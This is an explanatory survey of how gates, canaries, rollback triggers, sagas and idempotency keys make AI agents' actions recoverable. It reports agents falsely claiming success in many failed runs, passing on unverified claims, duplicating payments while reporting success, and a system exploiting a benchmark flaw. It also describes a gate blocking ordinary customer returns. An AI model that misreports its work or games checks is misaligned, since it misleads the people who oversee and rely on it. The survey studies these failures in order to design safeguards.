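POLAR, a gate that Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, described in October 2026, is closer to the planning approach. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before a call that changes something, the software checks the current state of the database and works backwards through the proposed steps, looking for an undo for each. It gives each undo a score between 0 and 1:

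| What the person has recorded | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | *w* |
| The action is reversible under a stated condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action reaches an outside party | 0 |

Here *w* is the author's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number the author chooses to represent a cost such as a cancellation fee. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

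Suppose a customer asks the online shop for faster delivery. The agent proposes to move the order to an earlier slot and then charge for express service. Moving the order back reverses the first step exactly, so that step scores 1.00 with full confidence. The shop can refund the charge but loses a small card fee. With a confidence of 0.90 and a loss of 0.10, the second step scores 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81. The inverse sequence is to refund the charge and then move the order back. Its score is the lower of the two step scores, 0.81, so POLAR allows both steps.

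If the author had set the loss at 0.12, the refund would score 0.792 and POLAR would block the plan. If the agent also proposed to e-mail the customer, that step would score 0 and so would the whole sequence. But ten charges at 0.81 each would pass, because the weakest-step rule doesn't add up the losses. POLAR calculates a total loss but uses it only to choose between recovery sequences that have already passed.

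A score of 0.81 combines two numbers that a person picked, so it doesn't mean that recovery has an 81% chance of working. Kang and colleagues call the inverse sequence a hypothesis, and their software never ran one to see whether it restored anything. The sequence still gives a reviewer specific steps to inspect, unlike a model's answer of "reversible" with nothing to support it.

They tested POLAR on tau-squared-bench with six models, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and type of task, with and without the gate. The reward measures how well the agent completed the customer's task, with a maximum of 1. The table gives the change in average reward when POLAR was on, rounded to two decimal places:

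| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Retail | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telecom | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations, but it fell in five of the six that involved the two strongest models, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B. Many of the smaller changes could be noise, since only four of the rises and four of the falls were clearly different from zero when Kang and colleagues compared matching runs of the same task. All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results don't show how the gate would affect a current leading agent, though the pattern isn't encouraging.

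POLAR treated returns and exchanges as reaching an outside party and so gave them a score of 0, which probably explains the retail losses. With gpt-oss-120B alone, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods. Returning goods is an ordinary customer request, and being hard to reverse doesn't make it a mistake. A version of POLAR that asks the customer for confirmation might avoid the problem, but the surviving records were too inconsistent for Kang and colleagues to report its effect.

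The search for a way to recover may have contributed little to the airline gains. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so the gate blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better simply because the gate blocks many changes that would have been wrong.

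Reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful, harmless or authorised by the customer. A blocked return that the customer wanted counts the same in that log as a blocked cancellation the customer never requested, so the experiment can't show whether POLAR made the agents safer.

### When the same call has different classes

Both systems depend on descriptions that people write for each tool, but a tool's name and description often don't settle whether a particular call is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi showed this by typing drafts into a web form, closing the browser tab and trying to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. A draft in an editor for formatted text was lost in all three browsers. If the page had saved every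 change on the user's machine, the draft came back in all three.

The registry puts closing a tab in R3, and the reviewer put the related tool for closing the browser in R4. Neither class fits a tab that saves every change or has nothing typed into it. Even saving a version in Git, which the registry puts in R1, had an exception, because the documented undo lost part of an unfinished merge.

Deleting a storage claim in Kubernetes raises the same problem, because whether the data survives depends on the reclaim policy, not the command. Giving the command a fixed label means assuming either the worst case, which leads to unnecessary approval requests, or the usual case, which is wrong when the policy is different.

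*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) assigns each action to one of four fixed classes. It uses the classes to calculate a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. Anyone can calculate this ratio before the agent starts. But one of the paper's examples of an irreversible action is deleting unique data without a backup, and the name of a delete tool doesn't show whether there is a backup. The paper also uses the ratio to estimate how many steps of a task will be hard to undo, which works only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine tools for reading and one for sending e-mail has a ratio of 0.9, even if all it does is send e-mail.

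A single scale from reversible to irreversible also leaves out properties that matter during recovery, such as whether an action can safely be repeated. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, contrast adding to a number with deleting a record. Suppose the shop's agent adds one to a stock count and the connection drops before it gets a reply. It can't safely repeat the call, because the first attempt may have worked. If it had been deleting an order, a second attempt would do no further damage. Deletion is safer to repeat even though it may be impossible to reverse, while adding one is easy to reverse.

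Whether an action can be undone can depend more on what other people do than on the tool or its arguments. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, but the supplier has already acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds but doesn't undo the supplier's action. Another supplier might not have opened the message yet. The agent makes the same call in both cases and usually can't tell which case it is in.

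A gate can deal with some of this by classifying each call just before it runs, using the arguments, the current state of the system and the age of the latest backup. POLAR already checks some conditions against the database. The group working on MCP's hints also plans to discuss whether software should evaluate some of them when a call is made. If the gate lacks the information it needs, the cautious choice is to classify the call as R4, so that a person has to decide.

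An action's class can be correct at first and become wrong later. The shop's warehouse prints its packing lists at 10:30. If an agent places a wrong order at 10:00, it can still cancel at 10:29, which costs only a card fee, so the mistake is R2. By 10:31 someone has to find the parcel and take it off the van, so the same mistake is R3. Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for such a time limit. A recovery plan needs one too, because the cancellation the agent planned at 10:00 will no longer work if the rollback trigger fires at 10:31.

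## Success signals and rollback triggers

How soon a rollback trigger fires depends on what it measures and how much evidence it requires. A sensitive trigger reacts early but also reverses changes that were working, while a cautious one may fire only after the planned rollback no longer works. Site reliability engineers have methods for choosing between these risks, and most also work for changes an agent makes.

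### Indicators, objectives and baselines

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter in its reliability handbook, defines a *service-level indicator* as a precisely specified measurement of some aspect of a service, such as the share of requests that fail. A *service-level objective* is a target for that measurement. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives an example from Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other businesses. The indicator is the share of requests in a ten-minute period that end in a certain server error, and the objective is to keep that share below 0.1%.

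Engineers call the number of failures an objective allows the *error budget*. If the online shop wants 99% of its orders to succeed, it can allow 2,880 of its 288,000 daily orders to fail. The normal failure rate of 0.5% uses half of this budget. A change that made every order fail would use the other half in about seven minutes.

The 0.5% is the shop's *baseline*, the value of the indicator when nothing unusual is happening. Later results can be compared with it only if the recovery plan defines exactly what counts as a failure. A customer who mistypes a card number also produces a failed order, but the agent's change didn't cause it. It also matters where the shop measures failures. If a button on a new checkout page doesn't work, no order reaches the server, so the server's failure rate may even fall. The shop would notice only if it also counted completed orders per minute or measured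 what happens in the customer's browser. Google recommends browser measurements for faults of this kind. It also warns against relying on averages, because a typical response time can look normal while 5% of requests take 20 times as long.

### Canaries and observation periods

The shop's migration plan compares failures after 10:00 with failures before. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls such comparisons risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. If a card company has an outage at 10:01, failures will rise whatever the agent did, and the shop may restore a snapshot unnecessarily.

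A *canary* avoids much of this problem. Engineers apply the change to a small part of the service for a limited time and leave the rest, the *control*, as it was. A card company's outage should then affect both. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes Google's own tool, which tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. The two usually share databases and networks, so a canary that overloads a shared database slows the control as well, and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore advises checking fixed limits too.

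The shop can't easily use a canary for its migration, because all its orders go into one database. It can use one for a new version of the checkout program, by sending 1% of customers to it. The monitoring must then report each version separately. In one of Google's examples, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, but the overall failure rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which may look like ordinary variation.

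Engineers watch the canary for an *observation period*, also called bake time, before they extend the change. The period should include heavy traffic, since many performance faults appear only then. Metrics also have to cover intervals no longer than the period. An "errors per hour" figure is misleading for a 30-minute canary because it includes errors from before the canary began. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time because overlapping ones can contaminate each other's results. This limit may be awkward for a company whose agents propose dozens of changes a day.

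Software can monitor the canary and reverse the change automatically. CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code tool, lets users attach up to five alarms to an update. According to AWS's *Roll back your CloudFormation stack on alarm breach with rollback triggers*, CloudFormation rolls back the whole operation if any alarm goes off during the update or a monitoring period of up to 180 minutes afterwards. When that period ends, CloudFormation begins disposing of the resources that the update replaced. The default period is zero, so unless the agent sets a longer one, disposal begins as soon as the update finishes.

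Cloudflare requires every team that owns a service to define the measurements that show success or failure, the stages of the release, and the steps to take if it goes wrong. Until the end of 2025, it applied this requirement to new software but not to configuration changes, which reached most of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies this gap as the common factor in two outages. The first, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the second, on 5 December, affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. By May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), configuration changes for products that handle customer traffic also went out in stages with automatic rollback. Agents typically change settings as part of their work, and these outages suggest that even a small edit can need a canary.

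Canaries probably prevent only some incidents. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation company Waze estimated canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those users would notice.

### How many failures should trigger a rollback

With 1% of the shop's traffic, the new checkout program handles two orders a minute, or 20 in ten minutes. Suppose that a healthy version fails on 0.5% of orders and a broken one on 5%, and that the agent must roll back after a single failure. If each order fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* orders is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

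- Healthy version: 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%
- Broken version: 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Twenty orders are too few to tell healthy versions from broken ones reliably. If the agent rolled back after one failure, it would reverse almost one in ten healthy versions and miss more than a third of the broken ones. Waiting for two failures would reduce false alarms to 0.4% but catch only 26% of broken versions.

With 200 orders, a healthy version produces one failure on average and a broken one produces ten, so the shop can set the trigger at five. The chance of exactly *k* failures is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* orders out of *n*:

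| Failures in 200 orders | Healthy version | Broken version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 36.9% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.67% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.74% |
| 5 or more (roll back) | 0.4% | 97.4% |

At two orders a minute, the 1% canary needs 100 minutes to process 200 orders, compared with ten minutes for 20. If the shop sent 10% of its traffic to the new version, it would reach 200 orders in ten minutes. In either case, a broken version would spoil about ten orders, as many as a full release would spoil every minute. The slower canary gives delayed faults more time to appear, while the faster one lets the agent continue sooner. Either test can stop early if the damage is obvious. If every order fails, even the 1% canary reaches five failures in two and a half minutes.

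False alarms add up when an agent makes many changes. If an agent makes ten healthy changes a day, the one-failure trigger would reverse at least one of them on 63% of days, and the five-failure trigger on about 3.5%. Google warns that operators may ignore or turn off a canary process that gives unreliable results. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* raises the same concern about agent monitoring and recommends more robust detection where the stakes are high or the action is irreversible.

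The five-failure trigger is still poor at detecting small problems. If a version failed on 1% of orders, twice the normal rate, the trigger would catch it only about 5% of the time. At full traffic, that version would lose an extra 1,440 orders a day. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. One customer who tries a declined card five times could set off the trigger alone, so the shop should probably count customers with failed orders rather than failed attempts.

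Published thresholds are only a starting point. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* suggests that an agent stop calling an outside service after, for example, 50% errors in 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row. Those thresholds would detect a collapsed service but would almost never catch a checkout program that fails on 5% of orders. Brahmbhatt and colleagues describe how Cloudflare tests its triggers against data from past incidents to see how quickly they would have fired. A shop with records of earlier faults could do the same before letting an agent rely on a trigger.

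### Why the criteria come before the action

Suppose the canary reaches five failures, and a tired engineer notices that two of them involve the same bank, decides not to count them, and lets the release continue. The bank may have caused those two failures this time. But an engineer who always finds a reason to excuse two failures effectively raises the trigger from five to seven, which lowers the chance of catching a broken version from 97% to 88%.

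Language models can easily produce such explanations. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined runs in which customer-service agents failed at their task. Of the eight model families, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest rate of false success claims, at 79% of its failures. Advani reports that the model tended to use its reasoning to justify the claim instead of checking it.

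In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), an operator decides what counts as success. Before the agent receives a task, the operator fills in a template with the success condition and a deadline. If the condition becomes true only after the deadline, the record still shows a missed deadline. The late result can guide recovery, but nobody can use it to change the verdict.

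A trigger fixed in advance can be wrong for the circumstances. If the card company is down, for example, restoring the database won't help. The shop could let a person override the trigger and record the reason, while the agent must still follow it. The shop also needs a rule about who sets the trigger, because an agent that writes its own plan could set it at 50% failures. That would satisfy a requirement to name a threshold beforehand but protect almost nobody. The safest arrangement is probably for the shop to set a limit for each kind of change and let the agent choose only a stricter one.

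### Measuring success without the agent

Fixed criteria don't help if the agent also reports whether it has met them. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs on tau-squared-bench, the customer-service benchmark that POLAR also used. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent told the customer it had taken an action, such as issuing a refund, when the database had no record of it. In telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. Telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

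Asking another AI model to read the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tested five models as judges with several prompts. Given one false claim of success and one real success, the best judge would have ranked the false one as more suspicious only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A similar problem can arise within a team of agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them.

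Orzechowski and colleagues compared self-reports with direct observation on a live storage service. Agents built on seven models had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds, and a separate program checked the site every three seconds. In 56 runs without an artificial fault, accepting the agent's word would have passed 21 copies that had not arrived in time. In six of those cases, the agent's own check had shown that the file was not there. When the experimenters delayed transfers by 35 seconds, so that no copy could arrive in time, accepting the agent's word would have passed 37 of 56. A single check by the separate program when the agent reported would have wrongly passed one copy in the first group and none in the second. But a single check can also reject a copy that is still on its way and will arrive before the deadline, which is why the program kept checking.

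The checking program ran outside the agent's session, could read the storage but not change it, and never showed its results to the agent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) similarly argues that a check the worker can't write to should make the decision, and that someone must still measure how often that check accepts bad work. For the shop, the failure rate should therefore come from the monitoring system through an account the agent can't edit. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the alarm, the definition of a failed order or the list of customers in the canary.

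An independent check can still measure the wrong thing. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page's request set its own limit of 100, so the new default had no effect. A test that counted the results on the page would have caught the error, even though a test of the setting would have passed.

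### Failures that the signals miss

*Silent corruption* is damage that the ordinary signals don't show. If the migration drops the postcode from one order in a thousand, each order still succeeds and the failure rate stays at 0.5%. A check of 200 random orders would have only an 18% chance of finding a damaged one, and the shop would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. A program that compares every old row with its new version would be better. Agents seem to be bad at noticing this kind of error unaided. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an obvious error, but in only 59% when it returned a believable wrong value. Orzechowski and colleagues' check for copied files compared only the number of bytes, so a damaged file of the right size would have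 passed.

Some harm begins only after the observation period. On 29 October 2025, Microsoft sent a faulty configuration through the stages of Azure Front Door, its service for delivering web traffic, and every health check passed. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that servers around the world crashed later, when they cleaned up the old configuration after reporting that the new one worked. By then the system had saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy, which it would use for an automatic rollback. Microsoft has since made the servers finish all this work before they report success, and has added stages and waiting time. Customers' changes, which used to spread in five to ten minutes, then took about 45, though Microsoft planned to shorten this after adding further protections.

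According to Google's report on its June 2025 outage, quoted in Willison (2025), faulty code passed a region-by-region release because nothing during the release made that part of the code run. A later policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and triggered the fault. Waiting longer during the release would not have helped, because it tested the new program only with the old data. An agent that releases a program should therefore also send it the kinds of input that the new code is meant to handle.

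*Missing measurements* are dangerous when software treats them as a sign of success. By default, a CloudFormation alarm with insufficient data does not cause a rollback, and users who want one must change the alarm's settings. Orzechowski and colleagues' program returns "not determined" when it can't read enough to decide, and never counts a failed reading as success. The shop's trigger should fire after a few minutes without data, because the agent's change may have broken the monitoring system itself.

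A health check can also pass too early. On 30 September 2026, Azure's network gateways restarted during an update and passed their health checks before they had recovered their routing information. The update then moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers lost their connections because neither gateway was ready, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

Failures may be hardest to notice when the chosen measurement improves. Suppose the new checkout program skips the fraud check. Fewer orders fail, so the canary looks better than the control, and the shop learns of the stolen cards weeks later. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. In that research, 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes broke a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. The shop can reduce this risk by pairing the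 failure rate with a measurement that should not change, such as the share of orders the fraud check examines. But it has to think of that measurement before the release, and no list of measurements will cover every failure.

### Rolling back or repairing forward

When a trigger fires, rolling back is usually the sensible default. The old version is known to have worked, while a repair requires someone to find the fault, write a correction and release it during the outage. For the canary, rollback means sending 1% of customers back to the old checkout program, which takes moments and loses no data. The shop can use a sensitive trigger because a false alarm causes little disruption.

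For the migration, by contrast, rolling back can do more damage than the fault. Suppose the new layout makes 5% of orders fail and the trigger fires at 10:03. Restoring the 10:00 snapshot erases 570 good orders and, if it takes 40 minutes, turns away another 8,000. Leaving the fault in place loses ten orders a minute, so it would take more than 14 hours to do as much damage. An engineer who can repair the layout within an hour should repair it instead of restoring the snapshot. If every order were failing, there would be no good orders to erase, and restoring would be better if the repair was likely to take longer than 40 minutes. If the new layout were corrupting old records, the shop should stop all changes to the database before deciding, because each minute of delay would make both repairing and restoring harder.

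The security site NHIMG warns that a mistaken rollback can restore a version with a known vulnerability, break logins or erase evidence of an attack. If the agent's change fixed a vulnerability that attackers were exploiting, a few failed orders might do less harm than reversing it. The shop can sometimes avoid this choice by releasing a new feature behind a switch. AWS's *implement change* notes that a team can then turn the feature off without rolling back the rest of the release.

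Automatic reactions can make an outage worse when they target the wrong cause. On 29 September 2026, a surge of traffic in Microsoft's Swedish data centres left the programs behind several AI services unable to open new connections to their database, although the database was healthy. Each program's health check required a new database connection, so the system kept restarting programs that were only overloaded, which left fewer to handle the traffic. The outage lasted almost six hours, and service began to recover only when engineers removed the database connection from the health check.

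The trigger field should therefore name the response as well as the threshold. For the checkout program, the response can be an immediate rollback. For the migration, the agent might stop, block further changes and call the database engineer, with a restore only if more than half of orders are failing. The plan also needs a way to check the rollback itself. CloudFormation stops monitoring its triggers while it rolls back an update, so an alarm that goes off then has no automatic effect. When Microsoft reversed the change behind its gateway outage, it began in one region and checked the results there before continuing to the others.

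## Carrying out the rollback

When a trigger fires and the plan calls for a rollback, software or a person has to reverse what the agent did. The three common methods differ in what they require someone to record beforehand and in how they affect other people's work.

### Snapshots, undo stacks and sagas

Restoring a snapshot works even if nobody knows which changes the agent made, so it helps when the agent's account is wrong. But it also erases everything else written since the snapshot.

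An *undo stack* holds an inverse for each change, with the newest on top. Suppose the online shop's agent raises the delivery charge from £4 to £5 and later to £6. Before each change, software puts the old value on the stack, so £5 ends up above £4. To undo the work, the software starts from the top, setting the charge to £5 and then to £4. If it started from the bottom, it would wrongly leave the charge at £5. The rollback affects only the settings that the agent changed, so the shop keeps its orders.

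Some steps can't be undone by restoring an old value. If an agent charges a card, reserves a coat and then fails to book a courier, the shop has to release the coat and refund the card. A *saga*, proposed by Garcia-Molina and Salem, runs these compensating actions, or compensations, in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensation Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the saga runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a courier booking may need the order number, so the shop should cancel the courier before it cancels the order.

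The sequence leaves out Cⱼ on the assumption that the failed step changed nothing, which may be false if the step failed because no reply arrived.

### Repeating a step safely

Suppose the agent asks a payment service to charge £60 and the request times out. The service may never have received the request, may have charged the card and lost the reply, or may still be processing the charge. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it tries again, it can charge the customer twice, an error that *UndoBench* (2026) attributes to standard retry loops. If it gives up, the order may go unpaid.

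Checking the list of charges before retrying can't always prevent a duplicate, as Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. If a request will take effect in 90 seconds, the list is empty until then, just as it would be if the request had never arrived. An agent that relies on what it can observe must therefore treat the two cases alike. To complete the task when the request never arrived, it must eventually charge again. If it does so within the 90 seconds, a customer whose request was only delayed pays twice. Waiting longer solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few services do.

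Li also measured how often this happens in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked first, and the check worked. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, which produces no error for an agent to notice, the write was duplicated in 74% of runs. Across the study, agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

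An *idempotency key* is a unique label, such as "charge-order-1234", that the agent attaches to a request so that repeating the request has no further effect. The service acts on each label only once and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li let every write accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second, for instance by adding "-retry1". When software outside the model attached the keys, 99% of runs performed every action exactly once.

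Waiting was a poor substitute when delays varied. If the delay was always 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave 99% success. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking succeeded only 84% of the time, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Compensations need keys too, because a refund can time out as easily as a charge. Suppose the shop has 50 coats, the agent wrongly reserves one, and customers then buy five, leaving 44 in the count. Setting the count back to 50 is safe to repeat but ignores the five sales. Adding one gives the correct answer, 45, but repeating the request makes it 46. Compensations that preserve other people's changes therefore need keys the most. The recovery plan should specify the key in advance so that a restarted agent doesn't create a new one.

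### How STRATUS decides whether to undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems without human help. Two of the agents, which detect and diagnose faults, can only read. A third attempts repairs, and a fourth reverses the attempts that fail. Each attempt is a *transaction*, a group of commands that STRATUS keeps or reverses as a whole:

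1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that no other STRATUS agent can change the system, and records a checkpoint of the current state.
2. It runs at most 20 commands.
3. It compares the severity of the fault with the severity at the checkpoint. If severity has not risen, it commits, which means that it keeps the changes. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

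Severity is a weighted sum:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × service violations + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The violations are breaches of promised service levels, and the unhealthy machines represent lost capacity. A complete crash has infinite severity. If alerts, violations and unhealthy machines had weights of 1, 3 and 2, for example, a system with four alerts, two violations and one unhealthy machine would have a severity of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12.

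Chen and colleagues work through several repairs, including these:

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine and start more copies | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit at 9 |
| Stop a program, upgrade it and start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit at 11 |
| Stop a program, install a faulty version and start three copies | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo to 15 |

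Both successful repairs temporarily made things worse. A rollback trigger that fired at the first rise would have stopped them, so STRATUS waits until the end of the transaction. Customers therefore experience the intermediate values of 18, 22 and 30. Chen and colleagues describe these values as hidden, which is true only for the other agents.

The paper proves that severity, measured between transactions, never exceeds its value when STRATUS first detected the fault. The proof covers one event at a time. Reading doesn't change severity, committing a transaction leaves it no higher than before the transaction, and undoing a transaction returns it to exactly its earlier value. So if severity was within the limit before any of these events, it is still within the limit afterwards.

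This proof assumes that undo is exact. STRATUS tries to make that true by refusing commands that have no inverse, blocking some destructive ones, and moving files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. For other changes, it saves the state of the affected Kubernetes objects, such as a program's settings, on an undo stack before each edit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change involves an application's own data or outside services.

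The proof also covers only changes made by the agents. The lock doesn't stop an engineer, a customer or one of Kubernetes' own controllers from changing the system. If a second machine fails during a good repair, severity may rise and STRATUS will undo the repair. The severity score can also miss harm caused by a repair. With the weights above, a repair that clears three alerts but causes one new service violation leaves severity unchanged, so STRATUS would commit it. Silent data corruption may not affect the score.

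The limit of 20 commands has a weaker basis than the rest of the design. Chen and colleagues chose it after varying the total number of steps an agent could take and finding that success levelled off after about 15. That test measured how often agents solved problems, not how reliably STRATUS could reverse 20 commands.

### What undo added in the STRATUS tests

To separate the effect of undo from that of trying again, Chen and colleagues ran three versions of STRATUS with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures:

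| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 69.2% (9) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% (3) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 15.4% (2) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

When STRATUS retried from wherever its last attempt had ended, it solved only one more problem than with a single attempt. It solved another six when it undid the failed attempt before retrying. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs left the system in a worse condition, which made each further attempt harder. This is good evidence that undo mattered to STRATUS, though with 13 problems, each one solved adds almost eight percentage points to the success rate. A simpler agent supplied with the benchmark solved six problems using the same model and no undo, twice as many as STRATUS without undo. The gain from undo may therefore partly reflect how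 heavily STRATUS's design relies on it.

A second benchmark, ITBench, showed no benefit from undo. When STRATUS could retry, it solved nine of 18 problems both with and without undo, compared with two when it had a single attempt. In eight problems, STRATUS exploited a weakness in the test. Restarting a failed program removed the artificial fault because the fault-injection tool didn't recognise the replacement. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. Chen and colleagues note that undo could still remove side effects that don't set off an alert, but ITBench mostly judged success by whether alerts had cleared.

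GPT-4o dates from 2024. A current model would probably find the right repair sooner, which would leave undo with less to do.

### Finding a compensation for each call

In a cluster, software can usually read an old setting and write it back, but an agent that books travel has to ask an airline to cancel. SagaLLM applies sagas to this kind of work. Chang and Geng's example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there, and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, SagaLLM cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight to Berlin, paying any cancellation fees, and then replans the affected part. It stores confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the model's context so that they are available during compensation.

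Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning puzzles. In one, a relative flying in for a family dinner landed three hours late, and Claude 3.7's revised schedule left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. SagaLLM assigns separate agents to check for such errors. "Compensation" here meant cancelling part of a schedule, so the result gives little evidence about refunds or real bookings.

SagaLLM also depends on a language model to write the code that carries out the plan and its compensations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves the recovery procedure into ordinary software. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that can do the job, and finally compensates the completed calls in reverse order. It reports these steps to the agent, which then decides how to continue.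 Developers can list which tool reverses which, or a tool's MCP description can name its counterpart. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to identify the reversing tool.

One of Perera and colleagues' tests asks an agent to book flights for three people, with the third booking rigged to fail. The agent must then cancel the first two. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while two ordinary agents failed every time, although one had recovery instructions. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four approaches failed all three runs. Another test involved scheduling jobs for a machine that had permanently broken down. When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits, it kept making new plans and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Three runs per problem are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's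 published code to run it. But the scheduling test shows that a rollback procedure needs a limit on its own actions.

A more serious weakness of RAC is that it treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it, whereas Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts unknown tools in R4, the irreversible class. Suppose the shop's agent e-mails a discount code to 5,000 customers before a later step fails. No tool can unsend the e-mails, so RAC would skip them and could report a complete rollback. A recovery plan should list the effects that a rollback can't undo, so that someone can decide, in this case, whether to honour the code.

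### Holding back effects that nobody can undo

The agent could also hold the discount e-mails until the rest of the work has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles each tool call according to what reversing it would involve. The software books a refundable hotel immediately, but it holds a confirmation e-mail and tells the agent that the message is in a queue. If the task then fails, for example because the flight is unavailable, the software cancels the hotel and discards the e-mail. *Cordon* (2026) also holds outside effects while it checks the task as a whole.

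When a task fails, Atomix labels each effect as *clean* if the compensation worked, *leaked* if it was irreversible and had already gone out, or *unresolved* if the compensation failed, was missing or left something behind, such as a cancellation fee. An operator can see the leaked and unresolved effects. These labels would be useful in any recovery record, because "rolled back" can otherwise describe all three outcomes.

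Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with GPT-4.1 on simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue. A method that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work completed 16, so the two were effectively equal. Several other methods, including saga compensation alone, completed at most 7%. In a separate test of e-mails, Atomix blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This works only if someone has correctly marked the e-mail tool as irreversible. Atomix also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together, because the first may go through before the second fails.

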